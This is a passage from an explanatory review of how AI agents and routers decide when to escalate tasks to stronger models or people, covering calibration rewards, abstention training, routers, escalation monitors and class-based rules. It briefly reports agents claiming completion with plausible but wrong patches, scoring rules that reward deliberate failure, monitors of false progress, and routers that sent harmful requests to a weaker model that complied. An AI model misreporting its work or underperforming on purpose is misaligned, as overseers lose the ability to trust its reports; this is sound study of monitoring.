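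This is evidence of some self-knowledge, but OLMoE's success rate is an imperfect measure of general difficulty. If a problem is hard for most models but not for OLMoE, a Qwen3 model that recognises the general difficulty will appear to have self-knowledge. Moran and Whiting's comparison with the average answer of 20 models was a harder test, which untrained models usually failed. Trained models might pass it, but a comparison with one small model can't show whether they would.

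### Handing over to a larger model

A better macro-F1 is useful only if the helper can solve the delegated questions. Yang and colleagues tested this on the 490 mathematics questions by sending the delegated ones to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Each model had one attempt.

| Arrangement | Accuracy with Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy with Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 60% | 69% |
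| Same number of questions delegated at random | 65% | 72% |
| Trained model decides | 73% | 80% |
| Large model answers everything | 86% | 86% |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model delegated 96 questions to the large model, and Qwen3-4B delegated 73. Delegating those 73 added about 52 correct answers, whereas delegating 73 at random would have added about 12. Qwen3-4B thus closed nearly two thirds of the accuracy gap to the large model while delegating 15% of questions.

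The mathematics labels were not ideal for routing because they described five attempts, while the router allowed only one. Suppose a model solves a certain question 20% of the time. It has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of solving it at least once in five attempts, so the question will probably be labelled "solvable", even though a single attempt will fail 80% of the time. Varying the number of attempts or the number of right answers required changed what the labels meant, but hardly affected how well the models learned them.

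The researchers therefore tried a different reward. The reward for solving a question is the small model's success rate, and the reward for delegating it is the large model's success rate minus a penalty. This reward gives the threshold derived earlier for a helper that can fail, but uses the helper's success rate on the particular question.

That matters on science questions, where Qwen3-1.7B failed 49.1% of its attempts. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model could correct at most 29.9 percentage points of these failures, because both models failed in the other 19.2. With the new reward, the small model chose what to delegate better than all the practical alternatives tested. At high fees, however, it learned never to delegate, partly because, on many training questions, it again made the same decision in every reply.

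Each fee also required a separate training run, whereas the fine-tuning on cost calculations described earlier taught a model to apply changing costs. If a model output a calibrated probability, the operator could change the threshold without retraining it.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer a question and then state its confidence, q, as a number between 0 and 1. With "correct" equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

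reward = correct − (q − correct)²

The second term is the Brier score. An answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one −0.01.

The model earns the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the average reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p², which increases with p. Hopeless answers given with zero confidence get a perfect Brier score but earn an average reward of zero, so training does not favour them.

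Some other scoring rules would give a model an incentive to fail on purpose. With a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0.

The researchers trained the model on HotpotQA questions, sometimes removing the passages needed to answer them. The table compares this model with one rewarded only for right answers. The last two columns are averages over six datasets that neither model had trained on.

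| Measure | HotpotQA, correctness reward | HotpotQA, calibration reward | Other datasets, correctness reward | Other datasets, calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The untrained model had a calibration error of 0.40 on the other datasets, so the correctness reward had made calibration worse, as expected from the earlier argument about rewarding guesses. The calibration reward cut the error by about half, to 0.21, which is still too high for an operator to rely on the stated probabilities as given.

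The calibration reward had less of an advantage for ranking answers. On HotpotQA, the average probability that the ordinarily trained model gave to the tokens of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the trained confidence. In a separate experiment on mathematics, a second model trained to judge the answers reached 0.78, against 0.67 for the trained confidence. An operator with past results from similar questions could recalibrate either of these signals. The calibration reward is more useful when the questions change. On the six unfamiliar datasets, none of the alternatives that Damani and colleagues tested had an average AUROC above 0.60.

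This method also avoids stale labels. The reward compares each stated confidence with the answer the model has just given, so the target changes as the model improves. Damani and colleagues suggest that this constant adjustment may help the confidence estimates carry over to new questions, though they did not test that explanation separately. The drawback is that the model gives its estimate after answering, too late to save the computation spent on a failed attempt.

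### Rewards for abstaining

Training can also reward abstention directly. According to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), the size of the reward for "I don't know" controls how much accuracy a model gives up to produce fewer wrong answers. In the simplest case, where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a reward of 0.3 for abstaining means the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 30%.

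Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, adjust this reward while training agents that search for answers. The adjustment depends on how well the model could handle the question beforehand and on its current attempts, which should keep the reward from becoming outdated. Precision was up to 10.3 percentage points higher than for agents that never abstain, with only a small loss of accuracy.

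### Learning from the price of help

In *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B to abstain without rewarding abstention. Their method, MASH ("Modeling Abstention via Selective Help-seeking"), let the model search Wikipedia and reduced its reward for a right answer if it searched unnecessarily. After training, they removed the search tool and counted any attempt to search as an abstention. An operator could treat the same attempt as a signal to escalate.

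The training needs no advance labels because the model attempts each question several times, and its current attempts show whether it needs to search. If at least one attempt succeeds without searching, a correct answer that used a search receives a smaller reward, or none under the strictest penalty. If the model succeeds only with a search, one search carries no penalty.

On one set of factual questions, the strictest version answered 36% without searching and was right on 57% of those, about the same as when it searched. Its overall accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 57.3% for a model that had no penalty and searched every time. Without the search tool, it abstained on 85% of the questions the original model always got wrong and 19% of those the original model always got right. Training on advance labels separated the two groups slightly better, with the model abstaining on about 85% and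 13%.

The result was very different when Gul and colleagues replaced the search tool with a helper that always supplied the right answer. In every run, the model learned within 50 training steps to ask for help on every question. It would have received more reward by answering the questions it knew, but it could discover this only by trying some of them alone. Once it asked every time, none of its attempts could succeed without help, so the penalty that would have discouraged asking disappeared.

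Search worked better as a helper in training partly because it often failed. This could be a problem for escalation, where the helper is usually a stronger model or an expert and so more reliable. Training with such a helper may require making the model attempt some tasks alone, so that it keeps learning which ones it can solve.

### Predicting a judge's grade

The methods so far mostly need answers that a program can check. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) instead had models predict, before answering, whether another language model would grade their response "great", "ok" or "bad". In principle, this also works for answers that a program can't check, such as essays and long explanations.

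Fine-tuning on past grades raised the average accuracy of these predictions by 52 percentage points for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, 24 points for the 3-billion version and 7 points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Accuracy fell by 2 points for MobileLLM, which has 0.9 billion parameters. The researchers also gave each model a "report card" with its most common grade on each of the five datasets. This required no training and also helped many of the small models.

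A model can score well on this test without being able to tell which tasks to escalate. If a small model gets "bad" on 90% of competition mathematics problems, it can predict its grade with 90% accuracy by recognising the subject and always answering "bad". It would then also escalate the 10% it could have handled. Ashley and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked best for the smaller models, whose grades varied less, which is consistent with this shortcut. They did not test the predictions in a system that escalates tasks. Fine-tuning also either requires a second set of weights for the predictions or reduces performance on the tasks themselves.

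### Larger models and longer tasks

The models trained for capability self-assessment, calibrated confidence, MASH and grade prediction all have 14 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models also need better judgement. Yang and colleagues prompted GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 models without training them, and these models also chose to solve more mathematics questions than they answered correctly. But the benefit of training may shrink as models improve. In the Qwen3 family, the macro-F1 after reinforcement learning was 0.80 for the smallest model and 0.75 for the largest on mathematics, and 0.67 and 0.57 on science. Larger models also gave mixed decisions on fewer of the questions, which left less material for the warm-up.

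Most of the training questions had short answers, so repeated attempts were quick. Five attempts at each of the 2,260 mathematics questions make 11,300 attempts. If each attempt were an hour-long software repair, labelling would take 11,300 hours of agent time, and every repair would need reliable tests. The HiL-Bench training described earlier used longer tasks, but it rewarded models for finding missing information rather than for judging difficulty.

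Labels also become outdated when an operator replaces the working model. Yang and colleagues simulated this by having one Qwen3 model decide which mathematics questions another should keep. Using decisions trained for it, the 1.7-billion-parameter model kept 78.5% of questions, almost exactly the share it could solve. It would have kept 89%, or 11 percentage points too many, using decisions trained for the 8-billion-parameter model. A new harness could have a similar effect.

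## Classifiers that choose the model from outside

A router is separate from the working model, so training the router can't damage the working model's ability to solve tasks. For the login bug, the router would read the engineer's report before either model starts and send it to the small model or the stronger one.

### How a router learns to choose

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) contrasts routers with cascades. A cascade can inspect a finished answer, but the operator pays for that answer even if it is useless. A router avoids this expense but has to choose a model using only the request and, sometimes, facts about the models, such as their prices.

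Many routers first convert the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A nearest-neighbor router then looks up how each model did on the most similar past requests. Suppose the small model solved 72 of the 100 most similar requests and the stronger model solved 90. Escalating should then raise the chance of success by about 18 percentage points, which the operator can weigh against the extra cost of the stronger model.

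Other routers use a classifier trained on the same kind of record. Collecting these records requires running several models on the same requests and marking the answers. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 33 models and about 24,000 prompts, which took about 1,000 hours on graphics processors and cost $2,772 in fees.

RouteLLM, a router from 2024, learned instead from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question and pick the better one. Using these votes, supplemented by a language model's verdicts, it learned to predict how likely a strong model's answer is to beat a weak model's. If the probability is above a threshold, the question goes to the strong model. This probability reflects the benefit of escalating more directly than an estimate of difficulty does. But people may also prefer an answer for its style,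 so the strong model's answer can be likely to win without correcting an error.

A router can also use records that nobody has graded. *Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) ran a language model and a full agent on 87 questions and stored their answers and response times. For each new question, another language model reads the most similar stored cases and decides whether a direct answer is enough. Averaged over three test sets, this took 60.6% less time than always using the agent and scored 28.6% better than always answering directly. However, one test set consists of the stored questions and another of paraphrases of them, so the averages probably overstate how well the method works.

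### Simple routers do as well as complex ones

*Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) compared nearest-neighbor routers with more elaborate ones on a scale that combines accuracy and cost. Choosing models at random scored 40.4, and choosing perfectly scored 64.9. A nearest-neighbor router using 100 neighbors scored 52.7, a simple linear model 53.1, and the most complex neural networks between 47.3 and 51.8. The nearest-neighbor router was also about 13 times faster than those networks, even though it ran on CPUs and they ran on GPUs.

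Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, found the same pattern with 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best method averaged 77.0% accuracy, and the nearest-neighbor router was less than 0.1 points behind. Two good routers could choose different models for up to 70% of the questions and still have similar scores, because each gained about as many right answers from the disagreements as it lost.

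A more basic test is whether a router does better than sending every task to the best single model. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this with 13 leading models of the time, of which GPT-5 was the most accurate. The best routers improved on GPT-5's accuracy by up to 4%, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several others didn't beat it. FrugalGPT, a 2023 cascade that tries models in order of increasing price, struggled to save money without losing accuracy. The commercial service OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5 alone, though it chose from a different set of models.

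Much of what routers gain seems to come from recognizing the type of task. *LLMRouterBench* also tested routers on 20 small models, and the best routers scored about the same as a rule that used the most accurate model for each dataset. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports a similar result for 14 models and 294 questions. Choosing the best model for every question would have produced 31 more correct answers than using the best single model. Choosing the best model for each of seven task types produced 19 of those 31 (61%), without estimating how hard each question was. But the best model for each type was chosen using the same results it was tested on, with only 42 questions per type, so this method would probably do worse on new questions.

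### How far routers are from perfect choice

On the five benchmarks in *The Routing Plateau*, even the best routers scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router, which would solve every question that at least one of the available models answered correctly.

This standard can be unfair because it counts lucky answers. Suppose nine models each have an independent 30% chance of answering a question correctly. At least one will be right 96% of the time, but a router can't predict which, so it can't do better than 30%. To measure this effect, Lu, Zhang and colleagues had each model answer every question in one benchmark ten times, and counted a question as solvable only if some model was right in most of its attempts. About 93% of the gap remained, so luck explains little of it.

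Most of the gap comes from questions that few models can answer. These made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap. On these questions, routers still tended to choose the model that was best overall, although another model often had the right answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues looked at 410 questions that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly. Two of the best routers chose a successful model for only 23% and 25% of them. Choosing at random would have succeeded at most 15% of the time.

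Lu, Zhang and colleagues increased the training set from 23,000 to 302,000 questions, used a larger embedding model and adapted it to the routing task. Together, these changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by only 1.2 points, leaving them 13.3 points below perfect choice. A nearest-neighbor router with the additional data and larger embedding model did just as well without the adaptation. The researchers suggest that routers may need part of a model's attempt as input, because the wording of a question may not reveal how hard it will be for a particular model.

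Deciding whether to escalate to one stronger model is easier than choosing among nine or twenty models. The router only has to predict whether the stronger model would do enough better to justify its price, rather than find the one model that answers correctly. The size of these gaps therefore doesn't show how well a router would decide when to escalate.

### Unfamiliar tasks

A router trained on past requests may have little relevant data when a new kind of work arrives. *RouterBench* (2024) reported that some early routers had trouble with complex tasks and newer models. Li trained routers on one dataset and tested them on others. The nearest-neighbor router lost 2.6 points on a combined scale of accuracy and cost, the smallest loss of any method, while one learned router lost 6.7.

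However, a small loss doesn't mean the router is still useful. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) removed each dataset in turn from the training data and tested the routers on it. They scored each router by its accuracy minus a penalty for cost, averaged over 13 penalty levels. On the two collections they used, the nearest-neighbor router scored 0.662 and 0.753. Always using the best single model scored 0.662 and 0.758, so the router was no better on either collection.

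The researchers traced this to which training questions were the nearest neighbors of the question being routed. When the training data included the question's own dataset, over 95% of its nearest neighbors came from there, so the router could pick whichever model did best on that kind of question. Without that dataset, most of the neighbors came from a single other dataset with a similar topic or format, which was rarely the most useful one for choosing a model. For instance, a medical question that needs a calculation might be matched with medical questions that need only a remembered fact.

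Torti and colleagues then replaced the embedding with the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had just read the question. This raised the nearest-neighbor router's scores to 0.701 and 0.773. Qwen was not one of the models the router chose between, so the activations contained no direct information about the candidates. With activations, the router more often matched questions that had the same answer format, such as multiple choice, but the researchers found that this explained only part of the improvement.

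Other routers can do much worse than a single model. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025), two learned routers averaged 44.6% and 52.5% on three unfamiliar tasks, compared with 64.5% for always using the largest model. The paper's own router reached 66.1%, but an operator still can't assume that a router that works on familiar tasks will work on new ones.

An operator can detect some unfamiliar requests by measuring how far each one is from its nearest neighbors and, as Li suggests, treating an unusually large distance as a warning. The router could then send those requests to the stronger model by default. This wouldn't catch the failures that Torti and colleagues describe, where a new question has close but misleading neighbors.

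### Routers in products

OpenAI built a router into GPT-5 in August 2025. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5 with 11 other routers on 8,400 questions. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy at every level of difficulty, but it was expensive and came fifth on a score that combines accuracy and cost.

GPT-5's high accuracy is weak evidence that its router chose well, since strong models alone could also explain it. *RouterArena* also ranks routers by how often they pick the cheapest model that would have answered correctly, but GPT-5 has no result there because the measure requires knowing which model answered. In ChatGPT, automatic switching is now the optional Auto function described at the start.

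Commercial routers were not consistently better than free ones. Microsoft's Azure router came second on the combined score, while Not Diamond, which often chose expensive models, came eighth. Most routers relied too heavily on their strongest model, but two open-source routers cut costs by about 35% compared with their strongest model while losing less than 2% in accuracy. Many routers also changed their choice of model when the researchers reworded a question or added typing errors, so two people with the same problem could get different models.

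NVIDIA's *LLM Classifier Routing* describes a feature of its Switchyard software that works with coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. A small language model reads the request and recent messages and labels the request "simple", "medium", "complex" or "reasoning". With the coding settings, the first two levels go to the weaker model and the last two to the stronger one. In NVIDIA's example, requests also go to the stronger model when the classifier's confidence is below 60%. NVIDIA does not report the classifier's accuracy, and a small language model's stated confidence may be no better calibrated than the self-assessments the classifier replaces.

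The operator can also set Switchyard to keep the first confident choice for the rest of the session. Switchyard then doesn't have to classify every message, but an agent that starts with the weaker model stays with it even if the task turns out to be much harder than it looked.

### When the difficulty appears later

A bug report that reads "login fails for some users" may describe a one-line mistake or a fault that involves three servers. No classifier can tell which from the report, however well trained it is. Most of the gaps in HiL-Bench also became apparent only during the work.

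One remedy is to escalate when the agent shows signs of being stuck. Khalil's *Auto-Router* describes a trigger that does this in LiteLLM, software that connects applications to many companies' models. LiteLLM's ordinary router classifies the latest message, which can be misleading. "Can you try a different approach?" is a simple message, but it may follow three failed attempts. The trigger therefore checks the agent's tool calls. If the newest call has been repeated, or has failed, at least three times in the last six calls, the next request goes to a model one level higher. Once the agent stops repeating itself, the router returns to its usual choice.

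This trigger needs no estimate of difficulty, and anyone can check why it fired. But it catches only failures that involve repeated errors, and many of the failed repairs in earlier sections came from agents that quickly finished with a plausible patch and no such errors. The feature is off by default, and LiteLLM asks users to share their results rather than publishing its own.

NVIDIA's *Escalation-Router Routing* describes a broader monitor. Every session starts with the weaker model. Before each turn from the third onward, a separate language model checks a summary of the session for repeated errors, loops, drift from the task, false progress or a premature claim to be finished. If it detects any of these, the stronger model takes over for the rest of the task. Unlike with the advisor tool, the working model does not choose when this happens.

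Because the judge can escalate at every turn, even a low rate of false alarms adds up. Suppose it wrongly flags trouble on 2% of turns, independently each time. In a 50-turn session that is going well, it makes 48 judgments and has a 62% chance of raising at least one false alarm. By default, one is enough to bring in the stronger model. Requiring two positive verdicts in a row, an option NVIDIA offers, would reduce the chance to about 2%. The real improvement would be smaller, because consecutive verdicts are based on mostly the same messages and the judge is likely to repeat an error.

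The judge can also miss real trouble. By default, it receives only the last 14 messages, each cut to 300 characters, so it may miss the error that matters or an agent that returns to the same failed idea every 20 turns. Wrong work can also look finished, which was a problem for the patch reviewers too. If the judge times out or returns an invalid answer, the weaker model continues, so an operator who doesn't monitor the judge's errors could have a system that never escalates. NVIDIA's request classifier does the opposite and defaults to the stronger model when something goes wrong. NVIDIA publishes no figures for how often the judge is right or whether its interventions help.

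### An outside model that reads the working model's signals

The decision can also combine outside judgment with the model's self-assessment. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built such a system for content moderation, where a language model decides whether a text or video breaks a rule and a person reviews the doubtful cases. Besides "yes" and "no", the language model can reply that the evidence is inconclusive or that the rule doesn't clearly cover the case.

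A linear model then estimates the chance that the working model's decision is right. It uses the probabilities the working model gave to the possible replies, its stated confidence, and whether it chose an inconclusive reply. If the estimated chance is below a threshold, a person decides. The type of inconclusive reply can also determine what happens next. A senior reviewer can take a case with unclear evidence, while an unclear rule may need rewriting.

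On English texts, the combined prediction had a higher AUROC than the best single probability measure for all seven models tested. The gain was large for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.84 to 0.93, but negligible for GPT-4o, which stayed at about 0.91. On videos in 12 languages, the combined prediction was better for only three of nine models. It was trained on only about 800 examples for the videos, compared with 3,500 for the texts.

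The working model's stated confidence was useful even though an outside model made the decision. Removing it from the inputs raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%, and removing the token probabilities usually raised them more. Asking the working model to reason step by step before deciding made it more confident but not more accurate in its confidence, so this step was left out.

The savings reported by Bachar and colleagues count each caught error twice, because their formula leaves out the error's cost and then subtracts the same amount again. They estimated that a human review costs 64% as much as an undetected error. For GPT-4o-mini, their formula gives a cost of $38 with the combined prediction, $132 with the best single measure and $127 with no reviews.

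A direct calculation is less favorable. At these prices, reviews save money only if more than 64% of the reviewed decisions are wrong. The published scores imply that about two thirds were wrong for GPT-4o-mini and 59% for GPT-4o, so compared with trusting every decision, the reviews roughly broke even for GPT-4o-mini and lost money for GPT-4o. The combined prediction was still much better than the single measure at choosing what to review. For GPT-4o-mini, it caught a similar number of errors with 148 reviews instead of 331. It would also save money if errors cost more.

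### Outside judgment and self-assessment on the same tasks

*Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of predicting whether a small model would answer correctly. The table shows average AUROCs on three datasets that also supplied training data and on six that did not.

| Method | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
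|---|---|---|
| Asking the small model | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Comparing the meanings of its repeated answers | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Outside classifier that reads an embedding | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Probe on the small model's activations | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Asking the small model was no better than guessing. The outside classifier did better on average, but its lead on unfamiliar tasks came entirely from two of the six datasets, one of general instructions and one of mathematics. On the other four, asking the model scored slightly higher, and on social science questions the classifier was worse than guessing. Wu and colleagues' own probe, an outside program that reads the small model's internal state, was clearly the best at predicting that model's success.

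These results are for a small model and mostly short questions. Larger models can judge themselves much better on some tasks, as gpt-oss-120b did in mathematics, and outside predictions can be much better too. The predictor for coding tasks mentioned earlier, which uses only fixed properties of the task, had a much higher AUROC than Kaddour and colleagues found when models forecast their own repairs. But the tasks were different, so we don't know which method would predict better on the same repairs.

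Outside classifiers have practical advantages that AUROC doesn't measure. Most of the routers in *RouterArena* decided in less than a tenth of a second, whereas a reasoning model may solve half the problem before it gives an estimate. An operator can also check a nearest-neighbor router's decision by looking at the past tasks it was based on. *Routesplain* (2025) describes a router for software tasks that lets people inspect and correct its reasons, and it was about as accurate as an ordinary neural network. A router also doesn't inherit the working model's overconfidence, because it learns from the model's results rather than its stated confidence.

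A router can base its choice only on its inputs. Two engineers could file the same one-line report about rejected logins, one for a project with thorough tests and the other for a server that the agent can't reach. A router that reads only the report has to treat the two tasks alike, while an agent could discover the difference with its first few commands.

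## Rules that escalate whole classes of task

A class-based rule uses even less information than a router, because it depends only on the kind of task. The rule is crude, but anyone can read it and check that the system follows it.

### What a rule can depend on

The examples in the table come from the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and from *Drawing the AI-to-human line, and deciding who's accountable for it*, Fin's advice for companies that use its customer service agent, also called Fin.

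| Basis of the rule | What it escalates |
|---|---|
| Subject | Medical, legal or financial questions |
| Type of action | Editing a file or running a command |
| Reversibility | Permanently deleting data, sending a message, making a payment |
| Stakes | Purchases above a set amount |
| Customer | Premium accounts, vulnerable people |
| Unusual behavior | Choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median |

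IMDA also describes the default rules in CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent. CodeBuddy can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, run commands or fetch web pages. Approval to edit lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent. Users can loosen the defaults for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to live systems. None of these rules depends on how hard the task is.

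### How a task gets its class

Software can identify some classes of task from a data field, such as the value of an order, but others depend on what a message means. Perrott's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules* distinguishes rules based on data from guidance written in ordinary language, which a model has to interpret.

When a task involves using a tool, the tool's developer often decides which class the action belongs to. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, and the agent's software can use these marks to determine when to ask for confirmation. An unmarked tool counts as destructive, although some software applies this default loosely. The marks are only hints, since a tool marked read-only can still delete files. The risk also depends on what else the agent can do. A tool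 that searches email may be harmless alone, but it is dangerous if the agent has just read a malicious web page and can also send data out.

Language models can assign classes fairly reliably. In *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025), several models voted on which of ten categories applied to each coding problem, and they found 384 of the 405 labels in a human baseline. But many problems belong to several categories, so an operator who escalates one category also has to decide how to handle problems that only partly belong to it.

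### Rules about difficulty and rules about permission

Some class rules replace a judgment of each task's difficulty. The operator has seen the agent do badly at a kind of task and doesn't trust it to pick out the ones it can handle. For example, during a period of frequent changes, Fin's own support team sent all pricing and billing questions to people, improved the material that the agent answers from, and later gave the questions back to the agent.

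Other rules apply no matter how capable the model is. A company may want a person to approve every payment to a new supplier because somebody has to be accountable for it, or because only that person knows whether the company wants to pay. Both reasons would still hold if the agent never made a mistake, whereas the billing rule would then be pointless.

High stakes can justify a fixed rule even when the only concern is error. If wrongly deleting a database is 1,000 times as bad as asking first, an agent should delete without asking only when it is more than 99.9% likely to be right. An agent might be that reliable, but the operator would need thousands of past deletions to confirm it, so it's more practical to require approval every time.

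Usually, a difficulty rule sends a whole task elsewhere before the agent starts, while an approval rule interrupts a single step. Under an approval rule, an agent working on the login bug could investigate the fault, write and test the repair, and stop only before changing the live server.

### What judging individual tasks could add

Suppose a coding agent receives 100 documentation edits, 100 bug fixes and 100 requests to make a program faster. It succeeds at 95% of the edits, 80% of the bug fixes and 40% of the speed improvements. The penalty is 1 for escalating a task and 4 for an error, and the helper is always right, so escalating is better when the agent's chance of success is below 75%.

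| Policy | Documentation edits | Bug fixes | Speed improvements | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 20 | 80 | 240 | 340 |
| Always escalate | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Escalate speed improvements only | 20 | 80 | 100 | 200 |
| Perfect foresight | 5 | 20 | 60 | 85 |

The class rule needs only three success rates, yet it costs a third less than escalating everything. An agent with perfect foresight would escalate exactly the 85 tasks it was going to fail. The class rule costs 115 more than that, which is the most that judging individual tasks could save. More than half of this saving would come from bug fixes, because their success rate is closest to the threshold.

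A realistic estimate would save less, partly because an estimate helps only if it moves a task across the 75% threshold. Suppose the agent can divide the bug fixes into 50 with a 98% chance of success and 50 with a 62% chance. Escalating the harder half adds 50 to the total, and the one expected error in the easier half adds 4, so the total for bug fixes is 54 instead of 80. Suppose it can also divide the speed improvements into 50 with a 70% chance and 50 with a 10% chance. These halves differ more, but separating them saves nothing because both are below the threshold and the agent should escalate them anyway.

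The same example shows why recalibrating an estimate isn't enough if the estimate can't rank tasks. Suppose the agent's estimates contain no information about which tasks will fail within each kind. Correcting them separately for each kind of task would give every edit 95%, every bug fix 80% and every speed improvement 40%. The agent would then escalate only the speed improvements, as the class rule does, for the same cost of 200. If the estimates didn't differ between kinds of task either, the correction would give every task 72%, and the agent would escalate everything.

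Estimates based only on a task's class can still score well. Across all 300 tasks, using the three class averages as estimates gives an AUROC of 0.80, because most successes are edits or bug fixes and most failures are speed improvements. Within each class, where every task gets the same estimate, the AUROC is 0.5. A good AUROC on a mixture of classes is therefore not enough to show that a model can judge individual tasks.

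### Measuring judgment within a class

Yang and colleagues checked for this problem in their study of capability self-assessment. Their 490 mathematics questions came from sources of very different difficulty: 300 from GSM8K, 100 from MATH500 and 90 from the AIME competition. A trained model could have scored well just by answering the GSM8K word problems itself and delegating the competition problems.

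The researchers randomly shuffled each model's decisions among questions from the same source. This kept the number of delegated questions in each source the same but removed any link between a decision and its question. The six models' macro-F1 scores fell by 3.44 to 9.61 points on average over 100,000 shuffles, and each drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The drop measures how much the models' judgment of individual questions had added beyond the effect of the source.

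For two of the models, the published results also include random decisions with the same overall delegation rate.

| Decisions | Macro-F1, Qwen3-4B | Macro-F1, OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 47 | 46 |
| Shuffled within each source | 70.5 | 83.3 |
| The model's own | 80.1 | 88.6 |

Most of the improvement over random decisions therefore came from treating the three sources differently. For Qwen3-4B, this added about 24 points, and judging individual questions added another 10. For OLMo2-7B, the gains were about 37 and 5 points.

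The balance would change with other tasks. Knowing a problem's source is especially helpful here because school word problems and competition problems differ unusually widely in difficulty. If all the tasks were bug fixes in one repository, their class would reveal little about how hard each one was. On Omni-MATH, a single benchmark not used in training, the trained Qwen3-4B kept 91% of the easiest problems and 6% of the hardest. Its decisions on individual problems had a macro-F1 of 67.

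### Fin's escalation system

Companies that use Intercom's Fin can write their own escalation rules, such as handing over any customer who is angry about billing. Yarullin (2025), in *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question*, reports that conversations with such rules made up 75% of Fin's traffic. Each time a customer writes, the system hands the conversation to a person, offers to do so, or lets Fin answer.

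A large language model originally decided whether to escalate. Intercom then trained a smaller classifier on four million examples. It reads the conversation and the company's guidelines, then predicts the decision, the reason for it and which guidelines apply. In Intercom's evaluation, it got 97.4% of decisions and 97% of reasons right, and it identified the applicable guidelines with an AUROC of 0.987. It now handles 90% of cases, with a reported accuracy above 98%. The rest, mostly very long or complex conversations, still go to a language model.

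Intercom also ran an A/B test on live users. The new system resolved significantly more conversations than the version it was compared with (p < 0.01), detected escalations half a second faster and reduced the cost per resolved conversation by about 3%.

These are the company's own results, and Yarullin doesn't say how much the resolution rate rose. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret without knowing how often escalating is the right decision. If escalating were right in only 5% of cases, a system that never escalated would be 95% accurate.

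The figures also provide little evidence about difficulty. The classifier mainly detects when a customer asks for a person, is angry, or raises something a guideline covers. It isn't trained to predict whether Fin's answer will be correct. If a customer politely asks a question that Fin will get wrong, and no guideline applies, the classifier probably won't escalate.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

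Class rules can also route requests by risk. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered these requests instead, and the user was notified. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Such a switch sends the request to a weaker model, so it isn't escalation. It also doesn't depend on whether Fable 5 would find the request hard. The better a model is at designing viruses, the more dangerous its help could be, so a high estimated chance of success would be a reason to hand the request over.

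The classes were deliberately broad. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because misuse could be catastrophic and dangerous work can look like ordinary research. The threshold for switching can be calculated in a similar way to the one for errors. If helping one attacker does 10,000 times as much harm as a needless switch, switching is worthwhile whenever the chance of misuse is above 1 in 10,000.

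In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define the biology class, with advice from experts, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this reduced biology-related switches by about 85%. Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

Anthropic had also planned to give worse answers to some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. After researchers objected, the company told Fortune (2026) that these requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8. Users who see the switch can rephrase the request or report a mistake. Without that notice, they may think the weaker answer is the best Fable 5 can do.

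A weaker model isn't automatically safer. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested routers meant to save money by sending easy questions to a weaker model. One of them sent 96% of a set of harmful requests to the weaker model. When tested in that role, Mistral-7B complied with every harmful request, while GPT-4o refused all those that came without a sophisticated attack. Risk-based routing therefore needs a second model that either has good safeguards or can't do much harm. Anthropic's Opus models have their own safeguards, which may also block the request.

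### How class rules fail

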